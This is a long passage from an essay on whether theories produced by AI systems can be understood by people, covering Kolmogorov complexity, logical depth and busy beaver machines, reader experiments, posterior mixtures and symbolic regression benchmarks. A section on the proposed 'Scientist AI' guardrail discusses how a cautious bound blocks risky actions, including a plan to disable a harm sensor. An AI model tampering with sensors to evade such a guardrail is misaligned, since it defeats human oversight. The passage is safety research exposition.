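The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that simplicity in this sense remains subjective as long as anyone may choose the language. The theorem that Grünwald explains, known as the invariance theorem, limits how much the choice can matter. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s. In symbols, with K_H(x) and K_M(x) for the complexities of x in languages H and M, and c for the constant, it reads

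|K_H(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in H that runs programs written in M. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest M program for x gives an H program for x that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter written in M for H programs, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

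Kolmogorov thought the constant hardly mattered for large objects. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he argued that the complexity of *War and Peace* has an effectively unique value. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says the same of the programming languages Lisp and Python, where the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. But a theory that a person can read is not that long. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on how the mind might encode short sequences, calls the choice of language a fundamental problem at that scale, because for any given sequence there is a machine that makes it as simple as possible.

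Let H be a language built from human concepts and M a language that a machine has developed for itself. The interpreter includes a dictionary that defines the machine's concepts in human terms. Suppose M has a thousand words without a human equivalent, and each takes 1,000 bits to define. The theorem doesn't rule out that a theory that takes 200 bits in M may need about a million bits in H, nearly all of them for the dictionary.

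The language can also change which theory the system prefers. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows that for any two strings, someone can construct a language that reverses which is simpler by giving the more complex one a very short code. Suppose theory A takes 200 bits in the machine's language, M, and 5,000 in the human language, H, while theory B takes 300 bits in M and 250 in H. A simplicity prior in M makes A 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as B before any data, while a simplicity prior in H makes B 2⁴⁷⁵⁰ times as probable as A. If both theories predict equally well, no amount of data will change either ranking. A system that uses M would write out A, and people might never see B, which they could have read.

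Ruthenis's idea of measuring length in Python addresses this, since the length would include the machine's dictionary. But Python has no built-in words for enzymes or interest rates, so it would also include definitions of concepts that readers already know. To account for what readers know, the computer scientist Stan Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes judging a mathematical proof by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that using a familiar concept such as a group adds almost nothing to the size. The same proof can then be short for a number theorist and very long for a biologist.

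### Ten rules and 47 million steps

A theory stated entirely in familiar words may still be hard to understand because its consequences take too long to work out. The physicist Charles Bennett devised a measure of this called logical depth, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). If the shortest program that produces an object is its most plausible explanation, that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. Other programs may produce the object faster, but only by already containing some of the result. Bennett therefore defines an object as d-deep, with a significance of s bits, if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Those s bits amount to ad hoc assumptions, which under a simplicity prior make the faster explanation at least 2ˢ times less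 probable than its compressed version.

A record of a million coin tosses is complex but shallow, because the shortest program that produces it just lists the tosses, and printing a list is quick. A million zeros are both simple and shallow. A complete table of the best moves in Go would be simple, because a short program could produce it from the rules by trying every line of play. But the table is also, as far as anyone knows, very deep, and that program would not finish within the lifetime of the universe.

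Turing machines, the simplest general model of a computer, show how little text such a computation can require. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a few states. For each state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the next state. Here are all the rules of one machine with five states, where "1RB" means "write 1, move right, go to state B":

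| State | Cell holds 0 | Cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | 1R, then stop | 0LA |

Each entry has 21 possible values, so the table takes about 44 bits. On a tape of zeros, this machine runs for 47,176,870 steps, stops, and leaves 4,098 ones behind. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, but nobody could prove until 2024 that it was the "busy beaver", the five-state machine that runs longest before stopping.

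*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, written in Coq, which establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines ever stops. General methods settled nearly all of them, but a few needed their own arguments. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is devoted to proving that a single machine never stops, after every earlier attempt to classify it had failed. When a volunteer used Claude to translate the Coq proof into Lean in July 2026, only that machine and one other were left unproved in Lean (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026). Their proofs followed within two weeks.

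With a sixth state, the rules take about 56 bits. Nobody knows the longest run of a six-state machine that stops, but Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that its number of steps would have too many digits to write down even with one digit on every atom in the universe.

Nobody knows whether one six-state machine, Antihydra, ever stops. Its behaviour can be described by a simple arithmetic procedure, which starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd. It then increases the number by half of itself, rounding the half down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, and the counter goes to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9. The machine stops if the counter ever reaches −1.

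BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* still listed the question as unsolved at the end of October 2026. People had simulated 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion, and the counter had passed 2³⁷. If even and odd numbers came up at random like heads and tails, the probability P(n) that the counter ever falls from n to −1 would satisfy

P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2)

The solution is P(n) = 0.618ⁿ⁺¹, where 0.618 stands for (√5 − 1)/2. For a counter as high as Antihydra's, this probability is less than one in 10 to the power of 28 billion, so the machine almost certainly runs forever. But this is not a proof, because the calculation treats the numbers as random when they follow a fixed rule. The question is closely related to a long-standing open problem about the powers of 3/2.

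Anyone can read Antihydra's rules in a minute, explain how each number follows from the last and work out the next one, but nobody can derive from the rules whether the machine stops. So a person can understand a theory's answers to some questions but not others, and the theory's length doesn't indicate which.

Enthusiasts singled out these machines because they are difficult. Near the end of the search, only about 30 of the five-state machines remained unsolved, so most short sets of rules are much easier to analyze. There is no special reason to expect a system that selects theories for accurate predictions to pick the obscure ones. But the consequences of short, useful theories can also be hard to work out. Newton's law of gravitation takes one line, but there is no practical general formula for the orbits of three bodies, so astronomers have to compute the positions step by step.

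Mathematics has an even starker example. In September, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) noted a preprint by Joseph Shunia that describes a 120-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. The machine's rules take about 2,100 bits. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If the preprint is right, it took that much text to prove that a machine whose rules fit on a page or two never stops.

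Scientist AI would be partly protected against very deep theories, since its inference machine would favour theories whose predictions it could compute. But a computer can run 47 million steps in well under a second, while a person doing one step a second for eight hours a day would need about four and a half years.

### What the shortest version leaves out

Readers rely on material that adds nothing to a theory's predictions, such as descriptive names, worked examples and reminders of earlier results. Bennett notes that a shortest program can't be compressed by more than a small constant, because any pattern left in it would allow a shorter one. The shortest version of a theory would therefore look much like a random string of digits.

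Antihydra illustrates the trade-off. The full machine fits on a line of 41 characters: 1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA. In June 2024 mxdys, a pseudonymous participant in the busy beaver search, reported its erratic behaviour, and another participant, Racheline, worked out the arithmetic soon afterwards. BusyBeaverWiki's commented Python version of that arithmetic is more than ten times as long as the original line, but it is the version that a newcomer can follow.

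The shortest version of a proof can still have some structure. Stating a repeated argument once, as a lemma (an intermediate result), and referring back to it makes the proof shorter, as with Ruthenis's oak trees. But suppose a proof uses a 500-bit argument only once, and naming it and citing it take 20 bits each. Making the argument a lemma raises the total to 540 bits, so the shortest proof doesn't include the lemma, even if it would have helped a reader.

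Letovsky is more favourable to compression. In the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud as they worked to learn how they understand code, and he built a program that rewrote code in terms of familiar patterns. He suspects that AI-written proofs may be hard to read partly because the AI failed to introduce definitions that would have removed repetition. He observes that elegance and symmetry, which people often ask for instead of brevity, often make a proof shorter too. He accepts that there may be other criteria, but thinks "it is hard to dispute that size matters".

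He is writing about proofs that are much longer than they need to be, whereas Bennett's result concerns programs that cannot get any shorter. The first rounds of compressing a long machine-made proof probably help the reader, because they replace repeated passages with definitions. But the last few bits saved are likely to come from cutting names and intermediate steps.

### Experiments on readers

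In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a way to test machine-made theories on people. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* summarises it, a weak learner improves its predictions with data, and a strong learner also states in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner teaches the result to people, who then perform better than if they had studied the data alone.

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reports that Stephen Muggleton and colleagues (2018) define a program's comprehensibility, for a given population, as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly and then putting it away. They also record study time. Their measure tests whether people can work out a theory's answers in new cases, but not whether they can explain why the theory gives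 those answers. Like Letovsky's measure, it depends on who the readers are.

Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Given a family tree, such a system might learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents. In their main experiment, people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could correctly apply the machine's definition of it to new cases. In another experiment, how well people understood the rules depended on the rules' complexity and on whether they contained anonymous symbols. Labels can therefore affect readers' understanding even though they make no difference to Wentworth's calculations.

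A machine's explanation can also make people perform worse. Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-player games with and without rules that a machine had learned. They proposed that rules help only within a "cognitive window", where a person can take the rules in and applying them requires less mental effort than playing without them. Compared with people who taught themselves, those who received rules inside the window did significantly better, and those who received rules outside it did significantly worse. The second limit resembles logical depth on a human scale, since a rule that is quick to learn may still take too long to apply in one's head.

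The order in which concepts are taught also affects how well people understand them. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people understood more when they met the concepts in order of increasing complexity, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Such a curriculum adds or rearranges text without changing the theory.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues compared different kinds of complexity. They showed people sets of if-then rules and asked them to work out an answer, verify one, or say whether a change in the facts would alter it. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, across all the tasks and both subject areas tested. This complicates the case for shortening a theory by defining new terms. A new term may shorten the text, but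 readers must first learn it, and if they use it only once or twice, learning it may take more effort than it saves.

People who can follow a theory may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

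Those experiments predate the current generation of AI systems, which can explain a rule in fluent prose and answer follow-up questions about it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested part of that ability. Earlier systems translated logical rules into ordinary language with hand-written templates. In this study, language models interpreted the rules and wrote the explanations, and other language models scored the drafts. The explanations were meant to teach a strategy for active learning, which means choosing which example to examine next. One group of people taught themselves, a second received the generated explanations and a third received concise explanations written by experts. The generated explanations were not enough to teach the strategy. Language models have improved since then and may now teach better, but the result is a reason not to let AI judges decide whether an explanation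 works for people.

All these experiments used rules that a person could study in one sitting. They show that people can use some short theories much better than others, but they provide no evidence that anyone could learn a theory of a million lines.

### Long theories

No one can take in a very long theory as a whole, even with good names and a well-chosen order. Someone who read one line of Alpöge's proof every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to finish. Following the argument would take far longer, since later lines depend on earlier ones that the reader would have to remember or find again.

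People may be able to understand a particular answer from a theory without knowing the whole theory. A tax adviser who has never read all of a country's tax law can usually say why a client owes a certain sum, because the answer depends on a few provisions that she knows how to find. But she relies on an index, other specialists and years of past cases to be confident that no obscure exception applies. The reader of a new machine-made theory would have no such history to rely on. To understand an answer, the reader would need the relevant part to be short enough to follow, and some reason to believe that the rest of the theory does not change the answer.

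A theory must therefore be short for people to survey it, but shortness is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to comprehend its answers. To get theories that people can comprehend, the designers of Scientist AI would have to measure a theory's length in bits using a vocabulary that readers already know, and penalise theories whose predictions take a person too long to derive. They could then use Michie's test to check whether people who have studied the theory do better on new cases than people who have seen only the data.

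## What if the answer is a weighted mixture of many theories?

Even if every theory in Scientist AI were short, familiar and easy to work through, its answers might be hard to understand, because each one averages the predictions of many theories. Statisticians call this average, or posterior mixture, the posterior predictive. For data D, a question X and a possible answer Y, it is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(τ | D) P(Y | X, τ)

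The sum runs over all theories τ. P(τ | D) is the posterior probability of τ, and P(Y | X, τ) is the probability of the answer under τ.

Suppose two theories of a new drug fit the trial data equally well, so each has a posterior of one half. The risk of liver damage is 1% under one theory and 61% under the other. The system averages them and reports 31%, which neither theory supports. Someone who has read both theories can explain this figure and look for an experiment to decide between them, but someone who sees only the figure can't tell whether the theories disagree or the risk is 31% under both.

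Bengio and colleagues say averaging improves safety because it makes confident mistakes less likely. In ordinary training, a network that relies on one of two equally good explanations scores as well as one that allows for both, so it might report a liver risk of 1% from that explanation alone. Likewise, when a safety rule has several plausible readings, the system should weigh the danger under each instead of settling on one that may contain a loophole.

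More data usually concentrate the probability on fewer theories. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) explain in *Bayesian symbolic regression* that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as observations accumulate, provided that its prior probability was above zero. But in a sufficiently detailed world, more data also bring new details into doubt. In the earlier example of a world with infinitely many details, about 320 are worth including after a million observations, and 32 details are so close to the threshold for inclusion that the odds on each are no better than two to one either way. Including or omitting each of those 32 gives over four billion possible theories, and even the most probable has less than a ten-millionth of the total probability. After a billion observations, about 550 details are in doubt.

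### A million theories on twenty lines

A mixture can be easy to read even if it contains a large number of theories. Suppose a drug might act through any combination of twenty mechanisms, each operating with probability ½ independently of the others. Each combination is a separate theory, so the mixture contains 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, theories of equal weight. Reading one per minute, eight hours a day, would take about six years, but twenty lines can describe the whole mixture, each stating that one mechanism operates independently with probability ½.

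A reader can also work out answers from those twenty lines. If the drug is dangerous only when mechanisms 3, 7 and 12 all operate, the probability of danger is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The reader can calculate this without looking at any of the 131,072 theories that predict danger. Mathematicians say that such a distribution factorises, meaning that the probability of a whole theory is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

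New data can remove this independence. Suppose an experiment shows that at least one of mechanisms 1 and 2 operates. Three possibilities remain (only 1, only 2, or both), each with probability 1/3, so each mechanism now has probability 2/3. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give a 1/9 chance that neither operates, which the experiment has ruled out. Adding a line about the pair to the summary fixes this error. But if the weights follow no pattern, a complete description needs over a million numbers.

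Causal graphs are harder to summarise. They have an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and the arrows may not form a loop. Three variables make three pairs, each of which can be unlinked or linked in either direction, which gives 27 combinations. Two of these are loops, so 25 graphs remain. Five variables allow twenty possible arrows, which again gives 1,048,576 combinations, but only 29,281 are free of loops, according to *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. With 21 variables, there are about as many graphs as atoms in the observable universe, according to *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (2018).

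The twenty arrows depend on one another, since arrows from A to B and from B to C rule out an arrow from C to A. The data add further dependencies. If A and C rise and fall together, an arrow from A to C is less necessary when the graph already contains a route through B.

The weights can be stored compactly. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard assumption that a graph's score is the sum of one local score per variable, each depending only on that variable's direct causes. For five variables, 80 local scores then fix the weights of all 29,281 graphs. For ten variables, 5,120 are enough. But to find the probability that A affects C, directly or indirectly, a person would have to add up the weights of all the graphs with a route from A to C. As with the busy beaver machines, the description is fairly short, but its consequences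 take too long to work out by hand.

### What each summary leaves out

The shortest summary of a posterior is the single most probable theory. Suppose further evidence raises the probability of each of the twenty mechanisms to 90%. In the most probable theory, all twenty operate, but the probability of that theory is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Someone who read only this theory would have a 90% chance of being right about any given mechanism, but would probably be wrong about at least one of the twenty. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compare predicting from the best theory alone to predicting a physical system's behavior from its lowest-energy state, which the system may hardly ever be in.

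Another option is to report the probability of each causal link. For ten variables that takes only 90 numbers, but it doesn't show which links occur together. Suppose observations of three proteins leave three graphs equally probable: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. In all three, A and C vary together, and B accounts for the connection. The links A → B and C → B each appear in one of the three graphs, so treating them as independent would give A → B ← C a probability of 1/9. But in that graph A and C would be unrelated, which the observations have ruled out. Treating links as independent also gives the wrong probability that changing A would change C. The correct probability is 1/3, because this happens only in A → B → C, but multiplying the probabilities of that graph's two links gives 2/9.

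The three remaining graphs belong to one Markov equivalence class, a cluster of graphs that imply the same pattern of statistical dependence. Reading one description per class instead of one per graph would shorten the list less than fourfold, since *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) estimates that there are about 27% as many classes as graphs. For ten variables, over 10¹⁸ classes would remain. The reduction stays limited for larger graphs, because Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* that the ratio of classes to graphs approaches a positive constant.

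Sparse graphs are a partial exception. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) shows that the classes of sparse random graphs grow at least almost exponentially in 1/p, where p is the probability of a link between two variables. The designers of Scientist AI expect sparse theories, so clustering might help more. But a larger cluster also hides more disagreement about the direction of the arrows, which anyone who plans to intervene needs to know.

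Sampling keeps each theory whole. The system draws, say, a hundred theories at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and a person reads them. The share of sampled theories that contain a link estimates that link's probability, and the reader can see which links occur together. But a sample tends to miss improbable theories. A hundred draws miss a theory with a posterior probability of 1% about 37% of the time, and one with a posterior probability of 0.1% about 90% of the time.

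### Sampling graphs and formulas

Deleu and colleagues built their sampler from a generative flow network, the method that the designers of Scientist AI propose for the world model. The sampler starts with a graph that has no arrows. At each step, a neural network either adds an arrow or stops, and a filter blocks any arrow that would complete a loop. Training adjusts the network until its chance of stopping at a given graph matches that graph's posterior probability.

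With five variables, the researchers could list all 29,281 graphs and compute the exact posterior. They did this for 20 data sets of 100 points, each generated from a different true graph, and the sampler's probabilities for links and for longer routes closely matched the exact ones. The researchers could not run this check on larger problems, so with 20 variables they compared the samples with the graph that had generated the data. The method did about as well as the best alternatives.

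They also tried real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The samples covered several equivalence classes, and often several graphs within a class, so the network had not converged on a single graph. But the link probabilities barely agreed with the graph that biologists accept, which may itself be incomplete. A link in that graph ranked above an absent one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and between 48% and 55% for rival methods. With 5,400 measurements, some from cells that experimenters had perturbed, the figure rose to 70%. An earlier method that calculates exact link probabilities reached 82%, but it does not produce whole graphs, so on this dataset a reader had to choose between a more accurate list of links and a sample of complete theories.

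Guimerà and Sales-Pardo work with formulas instead of graphs. Their program, the Bayesian machine scientist, assigns each candidate formula a posterior probability, draws a sample of formulas, each a line of algebra, and averages their predictions. When the measurements are precise or plentiful, the sampled formulas all resemble the true one, so a person who reads only the best one misses little. Above a certain noise level, no method can recover the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, the sample contains formulas that describe the same data in incompatible ways. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say this situation seems to be the norm with real data.

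### Many equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman described the same problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind that is nearly as accurate as the best one or as some reference model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as

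R(ε) = {f : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε}

where err(f) is the error rate of model f on test data, f₀ is the reference model and ε is the tolerance. If the reference model is wrong about 20% of patients and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate of 21% or less. Unlike a posterior, the set does not weight its members. Two models that are each wrong about 20 patients in a hundred may disagree about as many as 40 of them, since they need not be wrong about the same people.

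Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complicated. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has studied sets of about equally good models with Lesia Semenova and others, disagrees. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she argues that when such a set contains many different models, some of them are likely to be simple. The set can be thought of as a region in the space of all models. If the region is large, it contains a complicated model and everything close to it. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so one of those nearby models is probably simple. Random variation in the outcomes enlarges the region, because it limits how well any model can do.

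Rudin saw this when her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than a simple formula, which also helped power engineers spot errors in the data. She expects the effect to be weaker where the right answer is nearly certain given the input, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. Large neural networks dominate in such problems.

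By her argument, we could replace the mixture with one readable model that is as accurate as the rest. That may be enough for predicting manhole fires. But a system that relies on one model loses the safety gained by averaging, because that model could be as accurate as the others on past cases and still be the only one that predicts a new action to be safe.

Researchers can list the whole set only for some kinds of model. Rudin reports that software can find every good, sparse decision tree (a small branching sequence of yes-or-no questions) for a dataset, and *VAR* (2025) describes graphical tools for browsing the results. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a complete list is infeasible for most other kinds of model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that even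 where software can produce a complete list, the list soon becomes unmanageable. This survey also covers PRAXIS, an approximate method that finds more of the set than earlier ones and needs far less time and memory than a complete search. Other methods look only for the extremes of the set, such as the model that relies most on a certain variable.

### When a minority theory predicts harm

For a guardrail, the extreme that matters is the highest probability of harm under any credible theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. But if the committee always adopts its most pessimistic estimate, it can't underestimate the risk,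 because the correct estimate is one of those it considered.

In practice some theories are more credible than others. Here is an invented case:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 26% | 0.1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% |
| D | 4% | 90% |

The risk under the posterior predictive is about 3.7%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow this action. But if D is true, the action will almost certainly cause harm.

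The cautious bound in the 2024 paper goes through such a list starting with the most probable theory. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including that theory. If α is 3%, D stays, because its posterior of 4% is more than 3% of the full total. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the kept theories, here 90%, and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this figure, provided α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory.

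More data may also never raise a minority theory's weight. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, they make identical predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If the theory about the sensor has most of the weight, a plan to disable the sensor may look fairly safe on average. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the plan before the sensor has ever failed, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

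The researchers tested the bound on a simulated game with ten levers. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined how much each lever paid on average, which gave 1,024 possible theories. A payout above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the game. In 10,000 games at each setting, a guardrail with a small α blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked almost nothing, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did sometimes better and sometimes worse than a guardrail based on the average, so the bound, though proven, showed no clear practical advantage over averaging in this test.

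The cautious bound could greatly reduce what people have to read. They need only theory D to see why the guardrail blocked the action in the table, and they can then judge whether D is plausible or rests on a mistake. An approval is much harder to review because it depends on there being no credible theory that predicts serious harm, and reading even a hundred theories can't establish that. A reviewer would have to trust that the system had searched thoroughly, and Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of credible theories is much more difficult than approximating the posterior.

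That set may also be enormous. With the million theories about twenty mechanisms, all with equal priors, and δ at 5%, the proof requires α to be less than about one in 21 million. All 1,048,576 theories then pass the test before any data come in. With α at 1%, only 100 would pass, but since all the theories are tied, the choice of those 100 would be arbitrary and the guarantee would no longer hold. A simplicity prior makes this worse if the world is complicated, because each additional bit in the true theory halves the largest α the proof allows. A larger set also makes excessive caution more likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful.

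They also expect a full theory of the evidence to be too large for the bound to be calculated efficiently. They suggest using partial explanations instead, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before making a risky decision. For the drug with twenty mechanisms, such a story can be as short as one sentence, because mechanisms 3, 7 and 12 operate together in all 131,072 theories that predict danger. A doctor could read that sentence and ask for a test of mechanism 7. The 2024 paper leaves open how to derive a bound from such stories.

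## Do the laws that machines find in data come out readable?

Researchers have used computers to look for laws in data since the 1970s, so there are past results to examine as well as arguments. Most of these results come from symbolic regression, the automatic search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. The formulas are nearly always short enough to read because the programs search only for short ones. It is less certain that the formulas are correct, or that every field has a short one.

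### How a program searches for a formula

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program for symbolic regression. PySR stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the tips. By default, a formula's complexity is the total number of branching points and tips, which are called nodes. Newton's formula for gravitational force, Gm₁m₂/r², has nine nodes if r² counts as r × r, with five for symbols and four for operations.

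PySR normally starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each about as simple as x + 3.2. It then works as follows:

1. Draw a few formulas at random from a population and score them by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for lengths that are already common there.
2. Copy one of the best and change the copy, for example by turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign, or swap branches between two formulas.
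3. Put the result in the place of the oldest formula in the population.
4. After many such rounds, simplify the formulas algebraically and adjust their constants to fit the data as closely as possible.
5. Record the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity, move some formulas between populations, and start again.

The program can use this record to list the formulas that offer the best trade-offs between simplicity and accuracy, called the Pareto frontier. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines a formula as being on the frontier if no other formula is both simpler and more accurate. Cranmer observes that scientists often choose a formula from the middle of such a list instead of the most accurate one, since other kinds of machine learning would serve them better if they wanted only accuracy. PySR also lets users redefine complexity, because a function that is common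 in particle physics may look bizarre to someone who studies fluids.

Long formulas are hard to find. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) write formulas as strings of symbols and point out that the number of strings grows exponentially with length. In their notation, the formula for the momentum of a very fast object, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), takes 14 symbols. Their 19 symbols for operations and constants, plus three for the variables, give about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length, though many are not valid formulas. At twice the length, there are about 4 × 10³⁷. No program can try them all, so programs rely on shortcuts that may miss the right formula.

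### A pendulum timed at a hundred lengths

Suppose a student times a gently swinging pendulum at 100 lengths between 20 centimetres and one metre, with random errors of about a hundredth of a second. L is the length, and c₀ and c₁ are constants that the program adjusts. The best formulas might look like this, with the mean squared error in squared hundredths of a second:

| Formula for the period | Nodes | Constants | Mean squared error | BIC |
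|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 1 | 1 | 976 | 693.0 |
| c₀L | 3 | 1 | 669 | 655.2 |
| c₀√L | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| c₀ + c₁L | 5 | 2 | 10.1 | 240.5 |
| c₀√(L + c₁) | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 7.2 |

The straight line c₀ + c₁L is not on the frontier, because c₀√L is both simpler and more accurate. The other four are, so the frontier alone doesn't settle which to choose. A common way to decide is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in the last column, which Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, use to rank formulas:

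BIC = n log σ² + d log n

Here n is the number of measurements, σ² the mean squared error, d the number of adjustable constants and log the natural logarithm. The formula with the lowest score is best. Adding c₁ reduces the error by 2%, which lowers the first term by 2.0, but the extra constant raises the second by 4.6. The student should therefore keep c₀√L. With 1,000 measurements and the same errors, adding c₁ would lower the first term by 20.2 and raise the second by only 6.9, so the longer formula would have the lower score. As in the earlier trade-off between a fixed penalty and a growing gain, more data favour the longer theory.

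In this example c₁ comes out at about two millimetres, probably because the student measured the string to a point slightly above the centre of the weight. The extra constant improves the predictions, but it describes how the student used the ruler rather than pendulums in general. Someone who understands the formula can work that out, but the BIC scores any improvement in fit the same way, whatever its source.

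### From textbook equations to new ones

Udrescu and Tegmark generated data from 100 equations in the physicist Richard Feynman's lectures. Their program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100, while earlier publicly available software recovered 71. On a harder set of physics problems, the success rate rose from 15% to 90%. The program trains a neural network to fit the data, then uses the network to look for ways to simplify the problem. For the gravitational pull between two bodies, the data had nine inputs: G, the two masses and six coordinates. After removing the units, the program found that some coordinates mattered only through their differences, and it split the remaining problem into two smaller ones. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version that handles noise much better and looks for the best formula at each level of complexity.

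Real measurements are messier. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 methods on 24 datasets, including one of six data points from Kepler and one of 32 from the astronomer Edwin Hubble. No method was best on all 24.

Language models present another difficulty, because they may have memorized the answer. To prevent this, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) created 239 new problems for *LLM-SRBench*. They made 111 by rearranging one of Feynman's equations to solve for a different variable, and 128 by combining known terms with invented but plausible ones. The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations, and no system recovered more than about 28% of the equations with invented terms in any field. The rearranged equations were much harder than the originals even when both had at most 15 nodes, so some of the earlier success probably came from memorization.

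In the same tests, accurate predictions were far more common than correct formulas. One system came within 10% of every test value on 88% of the materials science problems but found the right formula for only 4%. Its formulas were readable, but a scientist who took them as explanations would usually have been misled. All the methods made larger errors outside the range of the training data.

Larger targets reduce the success rate further. NewtonBench, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes, has 324 tasks in which a language model runs simulated experiments to find an altered law of physics, such as a gravitational force that falls off with the distance to the power of 1.5. The tasks vary in the complexity of the hidden equation and of the system around it. The benchmark's creators reported in 2025 that success dropped steeply as the system became more complex. Required precision also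 matters. *LLM-ODE* (2026) looked for equations of systems that change over time, and every method found fewer equations as the permitted error shrank from a tenth of the variation in the data to a millionth.

Newer systems do better on some tests. *SymbolicLM* (2026), a language model trained for symbolic regression, recovered the exact form of about 58% of the equations in a Feynman benchmark. But on Shojaee and colleagues' 128 problems with invented terms, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still reports single-digit success rates for the methods it compared.

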